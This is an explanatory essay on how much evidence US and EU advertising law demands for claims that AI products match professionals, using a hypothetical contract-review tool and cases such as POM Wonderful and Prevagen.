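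"Reviews contracts as well as a lawyer" doesn't survive that second result. A footnote about the 27 clauses would contradict the slogan, and NAD doesn't allow a disclosure to contradict the main message. The evidence does support this:

> **This is a first check of your contract, not a substitute for a lawyer.** In October 2026, an outside researcher tested version 4.2 (the $40 plan) on 200 of our customers' leases, supplier agreements and sales terms. Version 4.2 found every serious problem in 91% of them, and thirty experienced small-business lawyers averaged 90%. It was much worse than the lawyers at finding clauses that could ruin a business, missing 27 out of 150 while they missed 3.

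Someone who reads only the headline will get an accurate impression. The text gives both scores without declaring the software the winner, because a 1-point lead is well within the margin of error.

The seller may well be reluctant to publish this wording. It could fix the fault and then test the updated software on 150 new dangerous contracts. If the software missed none and kept its 91%, the headline could become "Finds serious problems in small-business contracts about as often as a lawyer". Even then, "reviews contracts" would claim too much unless the graders also judged the software's advice to be as useful as the lawyers'.

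Two other rewrites look careful but still mislead:

- **"Scored 91% to lawyers' 90% in an independent test."** Both numbers are right. But most readers will conclude that the software is better than lawyers, which the test didn't establish, and nobody will guess that it misses nine times as many dangerous clauses.
- **"Nine in ten customers say our reviews are as good as a lawyer's."** This repeats Microsoft's mistake with a less qualified audience. The customers bought the service because they can't judge a contract themselves, so surveying more of them would not improve the evidence.

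### When the product or its users change

A statement about version 4.2 in October 2026 will always be true of that version. But if the page is still up when the seller switches to version 5, visitors will assume the result describes what they are buying. Protzmann advises companies that their evidence must match what the product can do at the time of publication. For a web page, the evidence must match for as long as the page stays online.

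Similarly, under the FTC's endorsement guides in the online Code of Federal Regulations, an advertiser that quotes an expert's recommendation should check that the expert still holds that view after the product changes materially. A company that cites test results should likewise check that they still hold after a material change to its AI product. No rule sets a timetable for retesting AI products, but the following would be reasonable for the contract reviewer.

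| What happens | What the seller should do |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or the plan's limits change | Retest before release, or take the claim down on release day |
| Only the price or the look of the website changes | Keep the claim and record why it didn't retest |
| Customers start uploading different contracts | Recalculate the scores for the new mix, and test any new type of contract before the claim covers it |
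| A severe error of an undisclosed kind comes to light | Suspend the claim until the seller knows how common the error is |
| A retest no longer supports the wording | Withdraw the claim everywhere |
| A year passes without any change | Retest with new contracts and lawyers |

Even if the company reused the same secret contracts and the lawyers' original scores, a retest would mean grading 200 new reviews. If two graders each spent 45 minutes on every review, at $300 an hour, that would cost about $90,000, which is too much for a company that changes its model every month. The company could save major changes for two releases a year or stop comparing its product with lawyers.

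The overall score isn't enough to approve an update. Versions 4.2 and 5 might both get 182 of the 200 contracts right, even though version 5 fails on 12 that version 4.2 handled correctly. The seller should read those 12 reviews and repeat the test on dangerous clauses.

A claim can also become false without any change to the software. Suppose the software scores 87% on leases and 95% on other contracts, while lawyers score 90% on both. If half the contracts are leases, the software averages 91%. If the service becomes popular with restaurants and leases rise to 80% of uploads, its average falls to 88.6%, and it goes from 1 point ahead of the lawyers to 1.4 points behind. The seller should therefore compare its customers' uploads with the test sample every few months.

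### When a reseller repeats the claim

Old claims can remain on other companies' websites. A brochure for SafelyYou (2024), posted by a chain of retirement communities, advertised "99.5% accuracy of fall detection" under the heading "Proven Results". Direct Supply's *Detect and Prevent Falls With Results-Driven AI Fall Protection*, a page by a company that sells the system, did state that the data on falls came from 32 weeks in 2019 and 2020 and that results would vary. A buyer could not tell from either document whether the figures applied to the current product.

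The FTC can pursue both the supplier and the reseller. In the "Active Listening" case, it alleged that MindSift worked with another firm to sell a supposed AI marketing service directly and also supplied it to Cox Media Group to resell. It brought separate complaints against all three companies. The Desk (2026) reported that Cox, the reseller, had to pay $880,000 and the two suppliers $25,000 each. The FTC intends the money to help Cox's customers recover some of what they spent, so the amounts may not reflect how much each company was to blame, but they show that a reseller can't count on the supplier to bear the cost.

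Online marketplaces may face similar claims. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) describes a lawsuit that seeks to hold Amazon liable for the allegedly false advertising of another company's non-AI product, on the theory that Amazon controls the listings.

If an accounting firm wants to offer the contract reviewer under its own name, the seller should give it exact wording for the claim, with an expiry date. Their agreement should require the firm to remove the claim within a few days of being told to. The firm should ask for the test file before publishing anything. If it changes the software's settings or adds its own instructions, it is selling a different product, which needs its own test. After withdrawing a claim, the seller should also search for copies still in use, because resellers sometimes forget to remove them.

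### Whether anyone reads qualifiers

One objection to these disclosures is that customers don't read them. A café owner will see "as well as a lawyer" and skip everything below it, so the disclosures may protect the seller more than the customer.

The objection is largely right about footnotes, and regulators have come to accept it. The FTC's 1980 endorsement guides let advertisers feature a customer's exceptional results if they added a disclaimer that the results weren't typical. The FTC ended that protection in 2009. Its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) states that online disclosures must be "unavoidable" to be effective.

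In 2024 Apple advertised AI features for the iPhone 16 as "available now" when some of them weren't, with a note at the bottom of the page saying that they would come later. NAD rejected the note but, as Mon recounts, accepted the prominent statements that Apple later put directly under each unfinished Siri feature. NAD's approval doesn't prove that people read the new statements. Buyers also sued Apple for advertising features that weren't yet available, and in May 2026 they asked a judge to approve a $250 million settlement.

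The better answer to the objection is to write a headline that needs no correction, which is why the rewritten advertisement has "Not a substitute for a lawyer" in large type. The seller can test the headline by showing the page to 200 business owners for ten seconds and asking if they could safely sign a lease after using the service. If 60 say yes, the headline has failed, even if the text below it is accurate.

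The details are still worth publishing because scrutiny by the minority who read them also benefits those who don't, such as the café owner. A competitor can use the details to challenge the claim, a journalist can ask why the test left out employment contracts, and a bank's legal department can decide whether the result applies to its own work.

A rival that has tested nothing can keep advertising "as good as a lawyer" until somebody stops it, and will probably win customers from sellers who word their claims honestly. The contract seller can challenge the rival's slogan at NAD, and having published its own study will make it harder for the rival to excuse not having one.

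## How much proof the law should demand

The tests proposed for the contract reviewer would cost its seller about $700,000. US law requires only a reasonable basis for the claim, which may not require a study that large. The longest dispute over how much proof is enough has been about health advertising, where the FTC gradually came to ask for randomised trials.

### From flexible evidence to randomised trials

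In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or comparison group, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. FTC orders used to require "competent and reliable" evidence and let experts decide what that meant for each claim. Shaheen, Mudge and Russell (2010), in *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation?*, traced the move away from this standard to a case the FTC lost in 2009. The agency had accused Lane Labs of breaking an earlier order by advertising two supplements without adequate evidence. The FTC's experts objected that some of the company's studies used rats, and that a study of bone density could not prove a claim about fractures. The judge refused to find a violation where credible experts disagreed.

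An appeals court later sent the case back for closer review, but FTC staff had already decided to write stricter orders. In 2010, settlements with Iovate and Nestlé required two human trials by independent researchers for certain claims, such as weight loss.

In 2013 the commissioners extended this approach to POM Wonderful, ordering the juice company not to claim that a product treats or prevents any disease unless it had two randomised trials. POM appealed, and in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the company had deceived people.

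The court found that POM had used evidence selectively. The company advertised a small heart study with no randomised comparison group but left out two larger, later studies with contrary findings. For erectile dysfunction, it promoted a study's results on a single unvalidated question, although the study's only validated questionnaire showed no improvement.

POM objected that trials cost too much and that participants would know whether they were eating the fruit. The judges replied that some of POM's own studies had used a placebo drink and that the company had paid for dozens of studies. More importantly for AI companies, the judges agreed with the commissioners that POM needed trials because of the claims it had chosen to make. A company that can't afford a trial may still describe its weaker evidence if it makes the limits clear.

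### Why the court rejected a fixed number of trials

The court upheld the requirement for one trial but struck down the requirement for two. The First Amendment to the US Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, but it limits how far the government can restrict truthful advertising. Under the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a restriction must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The Supreme Court later explained that this requires a "reasonable fit" between the rule and its purpose.

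Requiring one trial fitted the purpose, because POM's earlier claims had been deceptive without one. To test the two-trial rule, the judges imagined a large, perfectly run trial that every expert accepted as conclusive. Under that rule, POM could have advertised the result only by adding that the evidence was inconclusive. This would have been misleading, and consumers would have lost useful information about preventing disease. The FTC's own experts had also testified that the heart claims needed two trials, but that one could be enough for the claims about prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction.

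A second trial adds a lot of certainty. If a product does nothing, one well-run trial still has about a 1 in 40 chance of producing a statistically significant result in its favour. The chance that two independent trials both do so is about 1 in 1,600. The judges accepted that two trials are better than one, and three better than two. They objected to requiring a fixed number regardless of the trials' quality, but left the FTC free to require two where it could justify doing so.

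An order that required an AI company to have two studies before ever comparing its product with professionals would face the same objection. DoNotPay's order avoids it by not specifying how many studies are needed. However, the court's concern about cost has less force for AI. Repeating a heart trial means recruiting patients and following them for months, whereas a second team could test an AI contract reviewer on new leases within weeks. If the seller ran the first study itself, the FTC would have a good argument for requiring a second one by someone else.

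### The FTC's current position and the challenges to it

The FTC continued to require randomised trials after the POM decision. Davis+Gilbert's *The FTC's "Reasonable Basis" Standard Has Evolved for Disease Efficacy Claims* (2019) describes several 2018 cases in which the agency required such testing but left the number of trials to experts, including one about a pill sold as a diabetes treatment. In December 2022, FTC staff issued the *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which states that claims of health benefits will generally need randomised trials. It sets no number of trials but gives extra weight to results that independent researchers have repeated.

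Industry lawyers think this goes too far. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* complained about the removal of the word "flexible", which the 1998 guidance had used to describe the standard. Keller and Heckman's *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* objected that a claim to "support heart health" now seemed to need the same expensive evidence as a claim to "treat chronic heart failure". The body that hears appeals from NAD has nevertheless adopted the FTC's approach.

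In April 2026 the FTC acted against TruHeight, which marketed gummies and shakes as making children taller. The company relied on a single study that it had sponsored and that tested only one of its products. FTC chair Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the agency was taking no position on whether one company-sponsored study could ever be enough.

Some companies dispute that the law requires proof at all. Xlear, which sells a sinus product, sued the FTC to establish that the FTC Act bans deceptive claims, not unproven ones. It cited *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) report in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* that a federal judge in Utah dismissed the case as premature. The duty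 to have proof stands for now, but they expect another company to raise the argument when the FTC next sues someone.

A more immediate change concerns who decides whether the proof is enough. In POM's case the FTC commissioners weighed the experts' testimony, and the appeals court could only check that the record supported their conclusion. In March 2026 another appeals court ruled, in a case brought by Intuit, that the FTC must take false-advertising cases to federal court instead of its own administrative judges. According to Simpson Thacher, the ruling applies only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but companies elsewhere are likely to raise similar objections. If they succeed, judges and juries will more often decide how much proof a claim needs, as the judge did in the Lane Labs case.

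### Whether "as good as a doctor" is a health claim

Cooley's *FTC Revises Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023) notes that the 2022 guidance covers health apps and diagnostic tests as well as pills. A company that advertises an AI as equal to a doctor should therefore expect the FTC to treat this as a health claim, though a randomised trial is not always the right way to test such a claim.

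Claims that a product causes a health benefit need trials, and the commissioners accepted in POM's case that other claims might need less evidence. "Reads X-rays as accurately as a radiologist" is a claim about accuracy, which a multi-reader study tests directly. "Finds cancer early enough to save lives" is a claim about cause, so it needs a trial that compares patients whose scans the software read with patients whose scans it didn't.

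A medical chatbot advertised to the public as "as good as a doctor" also needs a trial, because people will assume they can act on its answers. Bean and colleagues' trial showed that people using chatbots can do much worse than the chatbots alone. The answers themselves may also be dangerous. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues examined 888 answers from four public chatbots to patients' questions and classified between 5% and 13% of them as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Draelos and colleagues did not estimate how often chatbots give unsafe answers in ordinary use.

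A company could not avoid the requirement with a disclaimer. The guidance gives the example of an app marketed as treating acne with flashing lights from a phone, with a disclaimer in equally large type that it is "for entertainment purposes only". The FTC considers the disclaimer ineffective because it contradicts the claim.

### The case for a strict standard

Strict rules make the most sense where buyers can't check a claim and a mistake can cost far more than the product, as in contract review. The FTC already applies a stricter standard to health claims that buyers can't check. In POM's case, the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the FTC's approach let companies use developing science while protecting people from claims that the companies' own evidence contradicted.

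A legal requirement for evidence also benefits honest sellers. A seller that spends $700,000 on testing and has 10,000 customers must recover $70 from each, nearly two months of the $40 monthly subscription. A rival that tests nothing can charge less, unless the law requires the same evidence from both.

### The case for a looser standard

Drug companies can use a good trial for decades because the drug stays the same, but an AI company may replace its model within months. Each retest of the contract reviewer would cost about $90,000. A company with 500 customers would have to recover $1,400 from each to pay for the original $700,000 study. Under a strict standard, only the largest firms might be able to afford to compare their products with professionals, whether or not those products are the best.

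A strict standard can also keep true and useful claims from the people they would help, such as café owners who now sign leases without reading them. This harm is hard to see because people don't complain about missing an advertisement they never knew about.

Shaheen and colleagues proposed choosing between the two positions according to how likely the claim is to be true. A strict rule does little damage when a claim is almost certainly false, such as "lose weight while you watch TV", but it does more when the claim could be true. More and more claims about AI could be true, since AI systems now match or beat people at many tasks.

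### Raising the standard with the stakes

A simple calculation shows how the amount of proof could depend on what buyers stand to gain or lose. Let *B* be the average buyer's benefit from believing the claim if it is true, *H* the loss from believing it if it is false, and *p* the probability, given the evidence, that it is true. The claim helps buyers on balance if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

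With invented but plausible amounts, the required probability varies widely.

| Claim | Benefit if true | Loss if false | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drafts emails as well as an assistant" | $100 | $25 | 20% |
| "Reviews contracts as well as a lawyer" | $400 | $3,600 | 90% |
| "Diagnoses illness as well as a doctor" | $1,000 | $99,000 | 99% |

The seller of the email tool could rely on a small comparison, partly because its customers can read the drafts. The seller of the contract tool would need an independent study and a test for severe errors, and the medical company would need clinical evidence. The Pfizer factors include these costs and benefits, but they don't specify how to weigh them against each other.

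This approach gives advocates of strict rules the protection they want where mistakes could do serious harm, and exempts many small firms from expensive studies. It does not help a start-up that wants to make a high-stakes claim but can't afford to test it.

The formula also reveals a difficulty, because the benefit may rise with the possible loss. Someone who can't see a doctor may gain enormously from a chatbot that really is as good as one. If *B* and *H* are equal, the required probability falls to 50%, however high the stakes. The right standard therefore depends on what people would do without the product. An owner who would otherwise sign a document without reading it has little to lose from imperfect software, but an owner who cancels an appointment with a lawyer to use it has a lot to lose.

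The claim "as well as a lawyer" is most likely to persuade the second owner to cancel. The seller could reach the first with a smaller claim, such as "finds problems that many owners miss", which it could test against owners instead of lawyers. In theory, even a seller with no evidence could advertise lawfully. The FTC (2016) accepted that ads for homeopathic remedies might not be deceptive if they clearly tell people that no scientific evidence shows the remedies work. An AI seller could similarly disclose that nobody has compared its product with a lawyer, though few companies would want to advertise that.

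### Rules that specify evidence in advance

The FTC usually examines proof after an advertisement has run, but under US medical-device law a company often has to show its evidence before it can sell the product. For most AI devices, the company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. That doesn't necessarily involve a comparison with doctors, so FDA clearance doesn't mean that a device performs as well as a doctor.

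New kinds of device need more proof. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and decides, without a doctor, whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Its developer tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care clinics. The software met both targets set beforehand, which were to detect at least 85% of cases and correctly clear at least 82.5% of the other patients. Even this careful study did not establish that the software was as good as a doctor, because it compared the software with specialist graders' findings, not with ordinary doctors examining the same patients.

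Device law also partly addresses the problem of outdated tests. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future updates, including the tests each update must pass, so the company doesn't have to apply again for changes the plan covers. An advertising regulator could accept a similar plan for an AI product that changes every few months.

By contrast, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. It does not set a minimum score or require a comparison with people. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review lists hiring, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone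 uses and medical devices among the products. A tool that checks leases for café owners is probably not high-risk under the Act.

The postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to specify how companies can comply. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay only postpones the problem. But the duty is fairly light for accuracy claims, because a developer has to measure its system's performance anyway to know whether it works.

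EU advertising law does cover the contract reviewer. Two directives, from 2005 and 2006, require member states to let courts or regulators demand proof of factual claims made to consumers and to businesses. If the advertiser doesn't supply enough evidence, the authority may treat the claim as inaccurate. UK courts have similar powers, and the UK advertising industry's code requires companies to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim. These rules specify who has to produce the proof, but not how much. In a case like DoNotPay's, a regulator could ask the company for its comparison with lawyers and, if the company didn't provide one, treat the claim as inaccurate without testing the software.

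### A written validity case

Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution relying on an AI's output should write a "validity case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each important claim. Their proposal was meant for judgments about people. In their example, an employer's software accurately predicts which workers will leave within a year, and managers describe a low score as evidence of poor diligence. The evidence supports the prediction but not the claim about diligence.

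The same method would work for advertisements. The seller would write down exactly what it claims, why its test measures that, what could have distorted the result, and why the result applies to its customers. An assessor would then reach one of four findings:

1. The claim has no clear meaning, so the seller must reword or withdraw it.
2. The meaning is clear but the evidence is too weak, so the seller must get more or claim less.
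3. The evidence supports a limited claim, and the seller may make only that one.
4. The evidence contradicts the claim, so the seller must stop using it and deal with the consequences.

At best, Workado would have received the third finding, and only for academic abstracts, because it could not have explained why its evidence applied to blog posts.

Mukundan and colleagues don't propose who should pay. For an advertisement, the seller would naturally pay, and the extra cost would be small if the seller already had good evidence. The researchers want an independent assessor where the consequences are severe or the institution has an incentive to mislead, as an advertiser does. A regulator could not read a document for every AI advertisement, so it would probably have to request them selectively. Mukundan and colleagues also concede that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.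 A company like DoNotPay, with no test, might still have written a confident document that nobody examined.

### Independent verification bodies

An independent verification organisation is a licensed group of experts that tests whether an AI system meets set requirements. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say these organisations should examine products in use as well as the most powerful models. Each finding would cover only the version and use tested.

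Kalkar and colleagues are mainly concerned about who pays the evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating. To prevent the same problem in AI evaluation, Kalkar and colleagues would make AI companies pay into a shared fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator for each job, and an oversight body would license evaluators and recheck samples of their work. Drug companies already pay fees towards the FDA's review of their products without choosing the reviewers.

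Such a system could cover products like Evolv's weapon scanners, where a missed knife can kill a pupil. Evolv and similar companies would have paid into the fund. An evaluator could have measured missed weapons and false alarms at the settings schools used, and published a summary before more schools bought the scanners. This could have prevented the 2022 stabbing only if the school had acted on the result.

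The laws passed so far would have changed little in such a case. California's licensing system, created in September 2026, and Connecticut's pilot programme are both voluntary, though a company that passes Connecticut's can use the finding as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but only for catastrophic risks from large developers' models. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that qualified evaluators are scarce and many methods remain unproven, and would reserve independent verification for riskier uses. Checking every AI advertisement would overwhelm the available experts.

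### Test plans registered in advance

Medical researchers usually enter a trial in a public database before it starts, stating what they will measure. In its guidance, the FTC treats this as accepted practice for health research. Registering a test in the same way would cost an AI company almost nothing, and a public registry could record just the date and the plan. Regulators, rivals and journalists could then compare the plan with the advertisement.

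In 2017, for example, the FTC and New York sued Quincy Bioscience, the maker of the memory supplement Prevagen. Quincy's trial had found no significant overall benefit compared with a placebo, but the company advertised results from smaller groups that researchers had picked out afterwards. According to the complaint, the researchers ran more than 30 such analyses. If a product does nothing, 30 independent analyses have about a 53% chance of producing at least one significant result in its favour. The groups overlapped, so the true figure is different, but the risk is clearly large.

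A district court dismissed the lawsuit. According to the consumer group CSPI, the judge thought the authorities had shown only that the later analyses might be wrong. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury found that all eight of Quincy's statements lacked scientific support but that only two were materially misleading, according to Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance* (2026). The trial judge barred all eight, and an appeal was still pending in early 2026. If the law had allowed Quincy to advertise only the main result in a registered plan, the authorities could have relied on the failed comparison, without years of argument about the other analyses.

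Registration gives less protection for software than for medicine. An AI company could try several versions on the test contracts and then register a plan for the best one, unless an outsider kept the contracts secret until the plan was public. A drug company can't run a trial on hundreds of patients that quickly and secretly.
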